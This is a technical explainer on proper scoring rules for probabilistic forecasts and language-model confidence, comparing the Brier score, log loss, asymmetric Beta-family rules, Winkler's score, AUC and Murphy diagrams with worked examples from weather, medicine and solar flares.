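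Selten called a scoring rule *hypersensitive* if two forecasts can be arbitrarily close together and still differ by any amount in expected penalty. Log loss is hypersensitive, unlike the Brier score. Selten objected to this property because there is usually no good theoretical ground for stating a probability of 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, yet that difference could decide which of two theories scores better. The difference matters only to deployers with cost ratios between a hundred thousand and ten billion to one. Log loss gives them a combined weight of 11.5, five times what it gives to all deployers with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9.

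The opposite argument is that the Brier score is too lenient on forecasts that call a possible event impossible. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event with a true probability of 1/10 and two forecasters, one who always says 0 and one who always says 1/4. Their excess Brier scores are 0.0100 and 0.0225, so the forecaster who says 0 wins. Jewson considers this plainly wrong, because the event happens one time in ten, which refutes the first forecaster outright, while the second has only somewhat misjudged a lowish probability. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) states the general result that, for any event with a true probability p below one half, a forecast of zero beats every forecast above 2p under the Brier score. Earthquake probabilities are around one in a thousand, so a forecast slightly above two in a thousand would score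 worse than a forecast of zero.

The same holds at the high end of the scale, where a language model's confidence in its answers often falls. If 90% of answers are right, a model whose confidence is always 100% gets a better Brier score than one whose confidence is always 75%.

Jewson rests the case on intuition and deliberately sets aside the user's preferences, because he has in mind users who don't yet know what they will have to decide. A forecast of 0 misleads deployers with thresholds between 0 and 0.1, and a forecast of 1/4 misleads those with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.25. If thresholds are spread evenly and stakes are equal, the second group loses more in total, and the Brier score ranks the two forecasts correctly. But Jewson's verdict holds only if more users have thresholds below 0.1, or the stakes there are higher. That is quite plausible for weather, where most measured cost-loss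 ratios are in that range. The earthquake paper instead recommends choosing the score according to the task, with the Brier score suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) similarly recommends log loss to someone who needs to tell very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

The mathematician McCutcheon replies to Selten in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*. He points out that the penalty is infinite only when an event happens that was given a probability of exactly zero. If an event given one chance in a trillion happens, the penalty is only about 40 bits (27.6 in the natural logarithms used here). He thinks an infinite penalty is fair for a true zero, because anyone who held that belief would accept, and lose, any number of bets against the event.

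McCutcheon discusses hypersensitivity using an imagined coin toss in which a third outcome, such as the coin landing on its edge, has a probability of 10⁻⁵. A forecaster who states 10⁻⁵⁰ instead is off by 45 orders of magnitude, but the expected log loss rises by only about 0.001 because the outcome is so rare.

This second reply is correct about expected penalties, but one rare outcome can still greatly raise the average on a test set. If the coin lands on its edge once in 1,000 tosses, that toss alone adds 0.115 to the forecaster's average log loss, eight times the gap between models A and B. A grader can avoid this by capping confidences before scoring. With a cap at 99.99%, the penalty for any answer is at most 9.2. The cap removes all weight from thresholds above 0.9999, which matters only if someone uses such a threshold.

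Selten also argued from a property he called *neutrality*. Suppose one of two theories is right and we don't know which. It seems fair that the wrong theory should get the same excess penalty in either case, so the penalty for stating q when the truth is p should equal the penalty for stating p when the truth is q. The Brier score has this property, since (q − p)² is symmetric, but log loss does not. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that Savage had already shown in 1971 that only the Brier score has it for a yes-or-no event.

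This is because swapping truth and forecast turns the triangle round, moving its tall side from q to p, and the weighted area stays the same for every pair only if w is constant. For yes-or-no events, neutrality is therefore equivalent to weighting all thresholds equally on the C + M = 1 scale, although it sounds like fairness between theories. Someone who doubts that equal weighting suits users has no reason to accept neutrality.

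McCutcheon also rejects neutrality, but on different grounds. One forecaster gives event A a probability of 1/2 when its true probability is 1/4. Another gives an independent event B a probability of 1/4 when its true probability is 1/2. Under neutrality, the two errors are equally bad. But if each forecaster also gives the other event its true probability, and is scored on the four combinations of A and B, the first has an expected Brier score (summed over the four combinations) of 48/64 and the second 49/64. The Brier score now penalises the second forecaster more, even though both added only a correct belief. Log loss avoids this because its penalties for independent events add up.

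This oddity of the Brier score is real, but it appears only when someone scores several outcomes jointly. McCutcheon's main argument has the same limit. It builds on a theorem of Shuford and colleagues that, with three or more possible outcomes, log loss is the only proper rule whose penalty depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that happened. With two outcomes, every proper rule meets that condition, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other. McCutcheon says that the theorem has no two-outcome version. For a confidence that a single answer is correct, the case for log loss therefore has to rest on who uses the confidence, which is an empirical question about thresholds and stakes.

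### How much do rankings change in practice?

Researchers have often reported that the choice of proper scoring rule makes little difference. Bickel tested this on five years of midterm exams from a Stanford course in decision analysis. The 1,030 students gave a probability to each of four possible answers on 15 questions, and the course graded them by log loss. Bickel rescored the exams under the quadratic rule (the Brier score in another form) and the spherical rule. The rank correlations between total exam scores under the different rules were all above 0.99.

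Individual ranks can still change a lot when correlations are that high. On an average question, a tenth of the students would have fallen in the ranking by at least 5% of the class size under the quadratic rule, and on one question by at least 21%. Bickel also reanalysed an older forecasting experiment with 30 participants and found that one would have moved 11 places under the quadratic rule instead of log loss, and 15 under the spherical rule. The experiment's original author had concluded that the rules give essentially the same rankings.

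The rules rank students differently in these data because the quadratic and spherical scores depend on how students divide probability among the wrong answers, not because of the weight on extreme thresholds. Under those two rules, a student can put more probability on the correct answer than a classmate and still score worse. Bickel therefore recommends log loss where rank order matters. With only two outcomes, all three rules rank forecasters identically on any single question.

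Bickel's second reason concerns the forecaster rather than the user. A risk-averse forecaster will shade an honest probability towards the middle to avoid a very bad score. Log loss produced the least shading in most of the cases Bickel computed, even though its penalties are unlimited.

Scoring rules that rank forecasts identically on single questions can still rank them differently on average, because they weight deployers' thresholds differently. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) isolates this effect by comparing two errors of the same size in opposite directions. If the true probability is 0.8, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 both have an excess Brier score of 0.01. Log loss favours 0.7, with an excess of 0.026 against 0.044, because a forecast of 0.9 misleads deployers with thresholds between 0.8 and 0.9, which log loss weights more heavily than those between 0.7 and 0.8. The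 spherical score gives less weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, so it favours 0.9.

Merkle and Steyvers measured how large such differences can be in yes-or-no forecasts of world events, using ten people who had all forecast the same 21 events on a public website. The rank correlation between the Brier score and log loss was only 0.15. One forecaster came third under the Brier score but last under log loss, because they had made extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. The best forecaster under log loss was fourth under the Brier score. Under a third proper rule, whose weight peaks at a threshold of 0.8, the best forecaster was one who had come sixth under the Brier score.

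Merkle and Steyvers accept that the correlations might be steadier with more than ten forecasters. In their second comparison, they counted how many of 624 people did worse than the crowd's average forecast. Under the Brier score 519 did, which looks like strong evidence for the wisdom of crowds, and log loss gave a similar proportion. Under a rule with most of its weight at low thresholds, the number fell to 333, barely more than half. The events were coded so that "yes" meant a break with the status quo, such as a change of leader or a new conflict. The crowd's average was good at predicting that the status quo would hold, so it was much more useful to deployers who wait for strong evidence before they act than to those who need to prepare for an upheaval while it is still unlikely.

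## What do asymmetric scoring rules favour, and how can their weights be chosen?

The Brier score, log loss, the spherical score and the error rate all have weight functions that are symmetric around 0.5. A scoring rule is *asymmetric* if its weight function lacks this symmetry. It might, for example, give more weight to a deployer who acts above 80% than to one who acts above 20%. The crowd's forecast lost most of its advantage under an asymmetric rule with a mean threshold of about 0.10.

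Real deployers' thresholds are seldom spread evenly around 0.5. Most measured weather thresholds are below 0.15, and the clinic's is 0.98. An asymmetric rule is therefore often the natural choice, but someone has to set its weights.

### The Beta family

Buja and colleagues propose choosing from a family of rules with two parameters, a and b, in which

w(θ) is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1).

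When a and b are positive, this is the curve of the Beta distribution, which statisticians use for quantities between 0 and 1. Its mean and variance are

- mean threshold = a/(a + b),
- variance = mean × (1 − mean)/(a + b + 1).

The ratio of a to b sets the centre of the weights, and the sum a + b sets how concentrated they are around it.

| a, b | Weight proportional to | Mean threshold | Rule |
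|---|---|---|---|
| −½, −½ | 1/(θ(1 − θ))^(3/2) | none | boosting loss |
| 0, 0 | 1/(θ(1 − θ)) | none | log loss |
| 1, 1 | constant | 0.5 | Brier score |
| equal and very large | spike at 0.5 | 0.5 | error rate |
| 9, 3 | θ⁸(1 − θ)² | 0.75 | asymmetric, peak at 0.8 |
| 9, 1 | θ⁸ | 0.9 | asymmetric, peak at 1 |

Log loss and boosting loss have no mean threshold because their total weight is infinite. Boosting combines many simple classifiers into a strong one, and Buja and colleagues worked out the scoring rule implicit in it. Under this rule, the penalty for a wrong answer given with confidence q is √(q/(1 − q)), which is 9.9 at 99% confidence and 31.6 at 99.9%. The log loss penalties for the same errors are 4.6 and 6.9, so boosting loss weights extreme thresholds even more heavily.

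For deployers centred on 0.9, take a = 9 and b = 1. Integrating the elementary scores, and scaling the result so that stating 0% for a right answer costs 1, gives

- right answer: 1 − 10q⁹ + 9q¹⁰,
- wrong answer: 9q¹⁰.

The penalty for complete certainty in a wrong answer is 9, nine times the penalty for stating 0% confidence in a right one. For any positive a and b, this ratio is a/b. A wrong answer at 50% confidence receives a penalty of less than 0.01. The penalty barely changes between 20% and 50% confidence because only 0.2% of the rule's weight lies below 50%.

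The weights θ⁸ are centred on 0.9 in the sense that the mean threshold is 0.9, but they keep rising up to 1, and 61% of the total weight lies above 0.9. On the log-odds scale, the same weights peak at 0.9, or in general at a/(a + b). A developer who wants the weight close to 0.9 on either scale has to raise a + b. With a = 90 and b = 10, the mean is unchanged, the peak on the ordinary scale is at 0.91, and the standard deviation falls from 0.09 to 0.03.

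Merkle and Steyvers suggest choosing the mean first, from the relative cost of the two errors, and then trying a few values of a + b, which roughly expresses how sure one is of the mean. In their forecasting data, the sum mattered little as long as the mean was between 0.2 and 0.8. At more extreme means, which a clinic may need, the sum could still change the results.

A large a + b also has a drawback. With a = 30 and b = 90, a forecaster who always says 0.85 gets practically the same score as one who always says 0.50. The rule is strictly proper in theory, but Merkle and Steyvers call it "practically non-strict".

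### Winkler's rule and the base rate

The *base rate*, the share of cases in which the event happens, affects how easy a forecaster's job is. Where it rains on 5% of days, a forecaster with no skill who always says 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0475. Where it rains on half of all days, an equally unskilled forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Robert Winkler, a decision theorist, wanted scores that one could compare between such places. He noted in *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994) that the rules in use were all symmetric, so that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects the worst score at a probability of one half. His own rule makes the base rate the hardest case. It compares the forecast's penalty with the penalty for stating the base rate, r, and divides the difference by the largest improvement possible on that side of r. With Brier penalties,

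- score = [(r − y)² − (q − y)²] / (1 − r)² if q is above r,
- score = [(r − y)² − (q − y)²] / r² otherwise.

Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who states the true probability expects a score of 0 when that probability equals r and 1 when it is 0% or 100%. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) standardises any proper scoring rule this way and gives Winkler's result that the new rule is also proper. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) uses the version built on log loss, with r set to the base rate in the training data.

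Subtracting the forecast's penalty from that of the base rate does nothing to the weights. As Forbes (2012), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, explains, comparing a forecast with a fixed baseline in this way gives an equivalent rule. The asymmetry comes from the two divisors. They turn the Brier score's constant weight of 2 into

- 2/r² for thresholds below the base rate,
- 2/(1 − r)² for thresholds above it.

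At r = 0.5 the weight is 8 everywhere, so the rule is a rescaled Brier score. At r = 0.1 the weight is 200 for thresholds below the base rate and about 2.5 for those above it. Integrating these weights shows that the mean threshold is always r. Winkler's rule therefore suits a group of deployers whose thresholds happen to average to the base rate.

Winkler tested the quadratic version on rain forecasts that the US National Weather Service issued for 20 cities between 1966 and 1983. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) reports that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.87 with how often it rains in a city. The correlation was 0.76 for an ordinary skill score, which measures improvement over a baseline forecast and treats both sides of the baseline alike, and 0.44 for Winkler's score. This is good evidence that his score depends less on the local climate, but not that its weights suit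 the people who use the forecasts.

A decision maker's threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which the base rate of the questions doesn't measure. The threshold and the base rate may roughly agree for rare and damaging weather, where both are low, but they need not agree for a language model. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) evaluates "assessors", programs that predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly before it sees the question. The scale of the Brier score depends on how often the model is right, so the paper also offers Winkler's score, with r set to the model's average success, to make assessors of different models comparable. If the model is right half the time, every threshold has equal weight. If it is right 90% of the time, 90% of the weight goes to thresholds above 0.9. Assessors of these two models are therefore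 scored on scales with the same zero and maximum, but the scores reflect their usefulness to deployers with different thresholds.

Meteorologists have tied scores to the base rate even more closely. A score is *equitable* if all constant forecasts get the same expected score when outcomes follow the base rate. The elementary score has this property only at θ = r, where always acting and never acting both have an expected score of r(1 − r). Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, prove the general result and construct rules that are both proper and equitable, a combination that had seemed impossible. For a yes-or-no event, such a rule can put all its weight on the threshold equal to the base rate. They also show that when the weights depend on the climate, the score can favour different forecasts in different places. SEEPS, an equitable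 score that meteorologists use to evaluate rain forecasts from physics-based and AI models, can favour much wetter forecasts in dry climates than in wet ones, even when the predicted probabilities are identical.

### Weighting one class in log loss

Developers often handle unequal errors by multiplying the log loss for one of the two outcomes by a constant, which looks like another way to get an asymmetric rule. Suppose a developer who worries about confident errors counts every wrong answer nine times. The penalty is then −ln q for a right answer and −9 ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

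This rule fails the slope test for properness, which gives a weight of 9/(q(1 − q)) for a wrong answer and 1/(q(1 − q)) for a right one. The expected penalty is lowest where

q/(1 − q) = (1/9) × p/(1 − p),

so the model does best by dividing the true odds by nine:

| True probability | Best confidence to state |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 0.84 |

A deployer who treats these numbers as true probabilities becomes far more cautious than it meant to be. The support desk, with its threshold of 70%, now sends a reply only when the true probability is above 95%. The brainstorming tool's effective threshold rises from 20% to 69%, and the clinic's from 98% to 99.8%. This has the same effect as making a wrong action nine times as harmful for every deployer. Under an asymmetric proper rule, however, the best confidence is still q = p, and only the penalty for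 missing p varies with the threshold.

The class-weighted model misstates its confidence to every deployer, but a developer can repair it by multiplying its stated odds by nine. Rewriting the loss in terms of the repaired confidence gives a proper rule, whose weight at threshold θ is that of log loss multiplied by 9/(9 − 8θ). This factor is close to 1 for the lowest thresholds, 1.8 at 0.5, and close to 9 for the highest, so the class weights then favour demanding deployers, as the developer presumably wanted.

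As a shortcut for moving the centre of the Brier score, Flores and colleagues suggest shifting the log-odds of each confidence by a fixed amount and then taking the squared error. Their appendix presents the resulting score as an average over deployers, but it has the same flaw as class weights, which is that an honest confidence no longer gets the best score. This happens because squared error is lowest on average when the *shifted* confidence equals the true probability.

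### Scoring only a range of thresholds

Sometimes a developer knows little more than that the relevant thresholds lie in a certain range. Flores and colleagues have a simple recipe for this case. Move any confidence outside the range to the nearest end of it, which is called *clipping*. Score the clipped confidence with an ordinary proper rule, and subtract the score that the clipped label would get:

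S(clip(q), y) − S(clip(y), y).

The label is 0 or 1, so clipping moves it to one end of the range. The subtraction removes the penalty that clipping would impose even on a perfect forecast. With the Brier score and a range from 0.6 to 0.8, the penalties are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.28 |

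These numbers are the elementary scores summed over thresholds from 0.6 to 0.8, with the Brier score's usual weight of 2. Dividing them by 0.4 gives the average elementary score in the range. For a wrong answer with 0.95 confidence, the average is 0.70, because every deployer in the range acts and loses its own θ. The formula in the paper's main text again omits the factor of two. Log loss can be clipped in the same way, and its weight within the range is then uniform on the log-odds scale.

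The clipped rule is proper but not strictly proper. If an answer has a true probability of 0.75, only a stated confidence of 0.75 gets the best expected score. If the true probability is 0.95, every stated confidence from 0.8 to 1.00 gets the same best expected score. This is harmless for deployers whose thresholds are inside the range, but a clinic that adopts the model later has no reason to trust the exact value of any stated confidence above 0.8. Adding a small multiple of the ordinary Brier score would make the rule strictly proper again, but would also give a little weight to thresholds outside the range.

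### The dispute over decision curves

These range-limited scores are a response to Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, who argued in 2017 that the Brier score does not measure a diagnostic test's clinical usefulness, because it averages over thresholds that no clinician would use. They preferred decision curves, which let the reader look at net benefit for only the plausible thresholds.

Flores and colleagues reproduced their comparison of eight tests and strategies with a million simulated cases, 20% of them positive. The table shows five of the eight, which are enough to illustrate the problem. Lower values are better in the two Brier columns, and higher values are better for net benefit.

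| Test or strategy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score limited to 5–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Well-calibrated model | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Highly specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

By the ordinary Brier score, the highly specific test is the best of the eight, and treating no one scores better than using the highly sensitive test. This ranking is absurd if missing the disease is serious. The sensitive test gets 41% of patients wrong, but only 20% are ill, so most of its errors are false alarms. At a threshold of 5%, a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the sensitive test ranks first.

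So the objection is correct about the ordinary Brier score but much weaker against averaging itself. Net benefit is a rescaled elementary score, and one can average either of them over the plausible range alone. Limited to thresholds between 5% and 20%, the Brier score ranks the sensitive test first and treating no one last, and its ranking of all eight is almost the same as that of net benefit at 5%. The exception is treating everyone, which looks good at 5% but is worthless at 20%, and only the average reflects the result at 20%.

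Limiting the range of thresholds also makes the choice of scale matter much less. Net benefit divides the elementary score by 1 − t, which multiplies it by 1.05 at a threshold of 5% and by 1.25 at 20%. Over the full range from 0 to 1, this factor grows without limit as t approaches 1.

A model's performance across a range of thresholds can be reported as a decision curve or as a single average. Users of decision curves don't usually average them, partly because the area under such a curve has no clear meaning. A curve shows whether the ranking of two models changes within the range, and a clinician with a known threshold needs only one point on it. An average is more useful to someone who has to pick a model while the threshold is still in dispute. For preventive treatment of breast cancer, for example, published thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%. Scoring only that range reversed the ranking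 of the models that Flores and colleagues compared, one of which they had trained for a 2% threshold.

### AUC and the H-measure

Researchers in medical AI mostly report the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) rather than accuracy. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher confidence than a randomly chosen negative one. In the survey of conference papers by Flores and colleagues, accuracy was the most commonly reported metric at two of the three conferences, but at CHIL, which covers machine learning and health, AUC appeared in 78.8% of the relevant papers and accuracy in only 33.6%. The pattern held in a check with a second, stronger language model, and people checked a handful of papers by hand, so the broad pattern is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

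AUC seems to avoid the question of thresholds altogether, since it depends only on the order of the confidences. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that it doesn't. For a calibrated model,

AUC = 1 − (average elementary score) / (2r(1 − r)),

where r is again the base rate, and the average runs over thresholds drawn from *the model's own confidences*.

Suppose half of all answers are right, and two calibrated models rate them. Model J assigns confidence 0.30 to half of the answers and 0.70 to the rest. Model K assigns 0.38 to 80% of them and 0.98 to the other 20%. Their AUCs are nearly equal, at 0.700 and 0.692. J's average gives equal weight to deployers at 0.30 and 0.70, and the elementary score is 0.15 for both. K's average gives 80% of the weight to deployers at 0.38, whose score is 0.19, and 20% to deployers at 0.98, whose score is 0.01. K's grade improves because, unlike J's,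 it includes some very demanding deployers.

Hand objected that this makes the relative severity of the two errors depend on the model. Training teaches a model to estimate how likely a cancer is, but not how bad it would be to miss one. Flores and colleagues add that rare outcomes are often more serious than common ones.

Hand's alternative, the *H-measure*, averages over the same distribution of thresholds for every model, and he recommended the Beta distribution with a = b = 2. This removes the inconsistency because every model is now evaluated for the same deployers, but they may not be the right ones. Hand's distribution puts 94% of its weight between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 80% for the Brier score, and only about 0.1% above the clinic's threshold of 0.98.

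AUC does suit some decisions. A hospital with few intensive-care beds has to choose the patients ranked highest, whatever their probabilities, so a measure of ranking is appropriate if the number of beds varies. Most deployers of a language model don't have this constraint, because accepting one answer doesn't use up a place for another.

### Where the weights could come from

The most direct method is to ask the people who make the decisions. Experts can rarely name an exact cost ratio, but they can often say which ratios would be unreasonable. In medicine, a threshold is too low if the treatment would do more harm than any realistic benefit, and too high if no patient would demand that much certainty before accepting it. Flores and colleagues recommend eliciting these two limits and weighting everything between them equally. The method needs only two numbers, and its assumptions are easy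 to see. Its weakness is that the weight drops abruptly to zero outside the limits. With a range of 5–20%, a threshold of 20% gets full weight and one of 21% gets none.

A Beta distribution has no such edge, but it requires more information. Zhu, Zheng and Chan proposed in 2024 that an expert name the most important threshold, which becomes the peak of the curve. With a = 2 and b = 8, for example, the curve peaks at 12.5%, with 49% of its weight between 5% and 20% and 44% above 20%. An expert who was asked only for the peak may not have intended that distribution of weight. The peak also depends on the scale, since the same distribution peaks at 20% on the log-odds scale. Flores and colleagues object that few practitioners can say how spread out the distribution should be, or defend their answer. Trying several values of a + b, as Merkle and Steyvers advise, at least shows whether the answer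 matters.

Weather services can often find the thresholds in their own products. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology sends emergency services a thunderstorm outlook with three categories, separated at roughly 10% and 30%. Loveday and colleagues, who work there, want evaluators to establish which thresholds matter to users and choose a proper rule that weights them appropriately. To compare the outlooks fairly with ordinary probabilities, they use a proper score for forecasts in categories. A company that sells access to a language model could similarly record the cut-offs its customers set in their software. Some of those cut-offs would be defaults that nobody had thought about, so the records would need checking.

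The weights depend on both the thresholds and how much is at stake, but all of these methods identify only the thresholds. A deployer can instead state its full payoffs, and decision theorists have built scoring rules from such statements. Merkle and Steyvers consider this approach difficult or impossible in complex settings and when many decision makers use the same forecast.

### Who should set them?

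Models A and B from the earlier comparison show what is at issue when deployers disagree. Model A misleads only deployers with thresholds between 0.90 and 0.98, and Model B only those between 0.60 and 0.70. Suppose a group of support desks gives its range as 0.6 to 0.8, and a group of clinics gives its range as 0.95 to 0.99. Averaged over each group's own range, the excess losses are

- support desks: 0 with A, 0.0125 with B,
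- clinics: 0.0056 with A, 0 with B.

Model A is better if both groups' decisions count equally, but B is better if the clinics' decisions count more than 2.2 times as much as the other group's. Asking the groups more carefully about their thresholds won't settle the choice, because neither disputes what the other reported; the disagreement is about how much weight each group's decisions should get.

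In practice the developer sets that rate, often by keeping the software's default loss. Merkle and Steyvers point out that proper rules encourage forecasters to be honest but constrain the person who picks the rule much less. A developer that grades its own model has an interest in the result, so it should at least commit to the weights before seeing the scores.

Deployers have a better claim to choose the weights because they know how much errors harm them, but some of the harm falls on others. When the support desk sends a wrong reply, it saves an employee's time and leaves the customer with the problem, so it may well choose a lower threshold than its customers would. Patients may also disagree with their clinic, and with one another, about how much certainty to require before treatment. Measuring stakes in money favours deployers with expensive decisions, while counting every decision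 equally favours deployers that make the most decisions, however trivial.

Deployers don't need to agree on weights to grade a model, because each can compute a score limited to its own range. But a developer that trains a single model for all of them needs one set of weights, which determines how much a gain for one deployer counts against a loss for another.

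## How does a Murphy diagram compare two models for every deployer at once?

A developer choosing between two finished models can plot the loss at each threshold instead of adding the losses up, and so doesn't yet have to decide how to weight the thresholds. A model's *Murphy curve* plots its average elementary score against the threshold, and a *Murphy diagram* overlays the curves of several models. Each deployer finds its threshold on the horizontal axis and picks the model whose curve is lowest there.

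Ehm and colleagues named the diagram after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who described similar plots in 1977, and they trace the idea to a 1955 paper by Thompson and Brier. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri had already proposed the same plot for machine learning in *Brier Curves* (2011), calling it a Brier curve.

### Drawing the curve

Take a test set of n answers, each with a stated confidence and a known outcome. For a threshold θ, count

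- W, the wrong answers with confidence above θ, which the deployer acts on,
- R, the right answers with confidence of θ or less, which the deployer throws away.

Each of the W errors costs θ and each of the R errors costs 1 − θ, so the height of the curve at θ is

[Wθ + R(1 − θ)] / n.

Repeat this for every threshold, and then for every model on the same test set.

The curve covers infinitely many thresholds, but it can jump only at stated confidences. Between two neighbouring stated confidences, moving θ doesn't change which answers the deployer acts on, so W and R stay fixed and the curve is a straight line. When θ reaches a stated confidence q, deployers stop acting on that answer. The curve then drops by q/n if the answer is wrong and jumps up by (1 − q)/n if it is right.

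Between neighbouring jumps, the difference between the two curves is also a straight line, so if it isn't above zero at either end, it isn't above zero in between. Ehm and colleagues prove that it is enough to compare the curves at each confidence that either model gives and just below it, which takes at most 4n comparisons for n answers.

### Four answers by hand

Suppose two models, F and G, rate the same four answers, of which two are right and two are wrong.

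| | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Model G | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

G has a better Brier score (0.101 against 0.125), log loss (0.346 against 0.400) and error rate than F, so a leaderboard based on any of these would put G first. G's error rate is better because all its confidences are on the correct side of 0.5, while F gives 0.60 to a wrong answer.

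The next table gives the two Murphy curves piece by piece. Each range includes its lower end. The last column is twice the area between the curves, and it is positive where G is better.

| Thresholds | Height of F | Height of G | Better model | Twice the area between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | θ/2 | θ/2 | equal | 0 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | θ/2 | θ/4 | G | 0.0125 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | θ/4 | θ/4 | equal | 0 |
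| 0.40 to 0.55 | θ/4 | 0 | G | 0.0356 |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | θ/4 | (1 − θ)/4 | G | 0.0038 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 0 | (1 − θ)/4 | F | −0.0300 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | (1 − θ)/4 | (1 − θ)/4 | equal | 0 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | (1 − θ)/2 | (1 − θ)/4 | G | 0.0019 |
| 0.95 to 1 | (1 − θ)/2 | (1 − θ)/2 | equal | 0 |

For thresholds from 0.60 up to 0.80, F makes no mistakes, because its confidence is above the threshold for both right answers and at or below it for both wrong ones. G gives one of the right answers a confidence of only 0.55, so every deployer in this range discards that answer. The support desk, at 0.70, has an average loss of 0 with F and 0.075 with G. The brainstorming tool, at 0.20, does better with G, with an average loss of 0.05 compared with 0.10 for F. The clinic's average loss is 0.01 with either model.

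The last column adds up to 0.0238, which matches the difference between the two Brier scores (0.02375 before rounding). The largest contribution to G's lead comes from thresholds between 0.40 and 0.55, and none of the three deployers has a threshold in that range.

### Reading the diagram

The curve's height at θ = 0.5 is half the model's error rate. F has an error rate of 25%, so its curve has a height of 0.125 there. The Brier score is twice the area under the curve.

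*Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) uses the same scale, but Dimitriadis and colleagues, Loveday and colleagues, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues double the losses. On their diagrams, the height at 0.5 is therefore the error rate, and the area under the curve is the Brier score.

Deployers near 0 or 1 can lose a lot of money even though every Murphy curve is low there. The curves are low because the scale fixes the sum of the two error costs, C + M, at 1, and near the ends the more common error is usually the cheap one. To get its loss in money, a deployer multiplies the curve's height by its own C + M. If C + M is $10 for the support desk and $5,000 for the clinic, as in the earlier example, G costs the support desk 75 cents per answer and the clinic $50.

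The diagram is more useful with a line for a deployer who ignores the model and knows only that a share r of the answers is right. This deployer can act on every answer, for an average loss of θ(1 − r), or on none, for an average loss of (1 − θ)r, and the line shows the smaller of the two. It rises to a peak of r(1 − r) at θ = r and then falls. In the example r is 0.5, so the peak is 0.25. When θ is above 0.95, the curves of both F and G coincide with the falling part of this line, so neither model helps the clinic, which would do equally well by never acting.

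Where two models' curves cross, deployers with thresholds on opposite sides of the crossing prefer different models. Loveday and colleagues point out that two proper scoring rules can also disagree if their weights fall on different sides of the crossing. Any proper rule's average score is the area under the same curve after its height at each threshold is multiplied by the rule's weight there. For log loss, the ranges where G is better contribute 0.127 to its lead over F, and F's advantage between 0.60 and 0.80 reduces that lead by 0.072. The Beta rule with a = 9 and b = 3 is also strictly proper, but its weights peak at 0.8. Under this rule, F's advantage in that range is more than three times G's combined advantage elsewhere, so F wins.

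Two models' curves often cross. Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for Merkle and Steyvers's ten forecasters of world events, using data they describe as artificial but modelled on real participants. Only three of the 45 possible pairs had one forecaster who was at least as good as the other at every threshold. One forecaster had the lowest curve over a wide range of thresholds, but four others each did better than everyone else at some thresholds. These crossings explain why the Brier score and log loss ranked the ten forecasters so differently.

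The shape of a single curve can also reveal a fault in how forecasts are made. Loveday and colleagues compared the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's official thunderstorm forecasts with the automated ones that its meteorologists start from. The official forecasts were as good or better at most thresholds, but worse between 22% and 29%, with the gap peaking sharply at 28%. The meteorologists had regularly lowered probabilities to just under 30% to match the Bureau's three-category outlook, which has a boundary there. This helped users who act at 30% or more and hurt those who act slightly below it. An average over all thresholds would have hidden the second group's loss.

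Researchers have begun to use the diagram in AI evaluation too. METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI systems by their *time horizon*, the length of software task (in human working time) that a system completes with 50% probability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted new statistical models of the chance that each of 26 AI systems completes each of 228 tasks, and compared them with a baseline from METR's work. They tested the models on groups of related tasks left out of the fitting. At almost all thresholds above 0.4, the baseline's Murphy curve was higher than the new models' curves.

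In Nguyen and Fithian's setting, a threshold of 0.8 means giving a system only tasks where its predicted chance of success is above 80%, which is the same as giving it only tasks shorter than its 80% time horizon. The height of the curve at 0.8 therefore depends only on the model's estimates of the 80% horizons. A user who cares about 50% horizons should look at the height at 0.5. Because the score at a single threshold is noisy, they report an average over the surrounding ten percentage points.

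### Four forecasts of solar flares

Solar flares can disrupt communications on Earth, and several agencies publish the probability of one for the next day. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared forecasts for 577 days in 2016 and 2017. Flares of the class being forecast occurred on 30.3% of those days. The table shows four of the forecasts, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Royal Observatory of Belgium (SIDC), the Korean Space Weather Agency (ASSA) and Trinity College Dublin (MCSTAT).

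| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss | Error rate | Brier score due to miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | 0.144 | 0.449 | 0.205 | 0.006 |
| SIDC | 0.172 | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.014 |
| ASSA | 0.184 | infinite | 0.273 | 0.007 |
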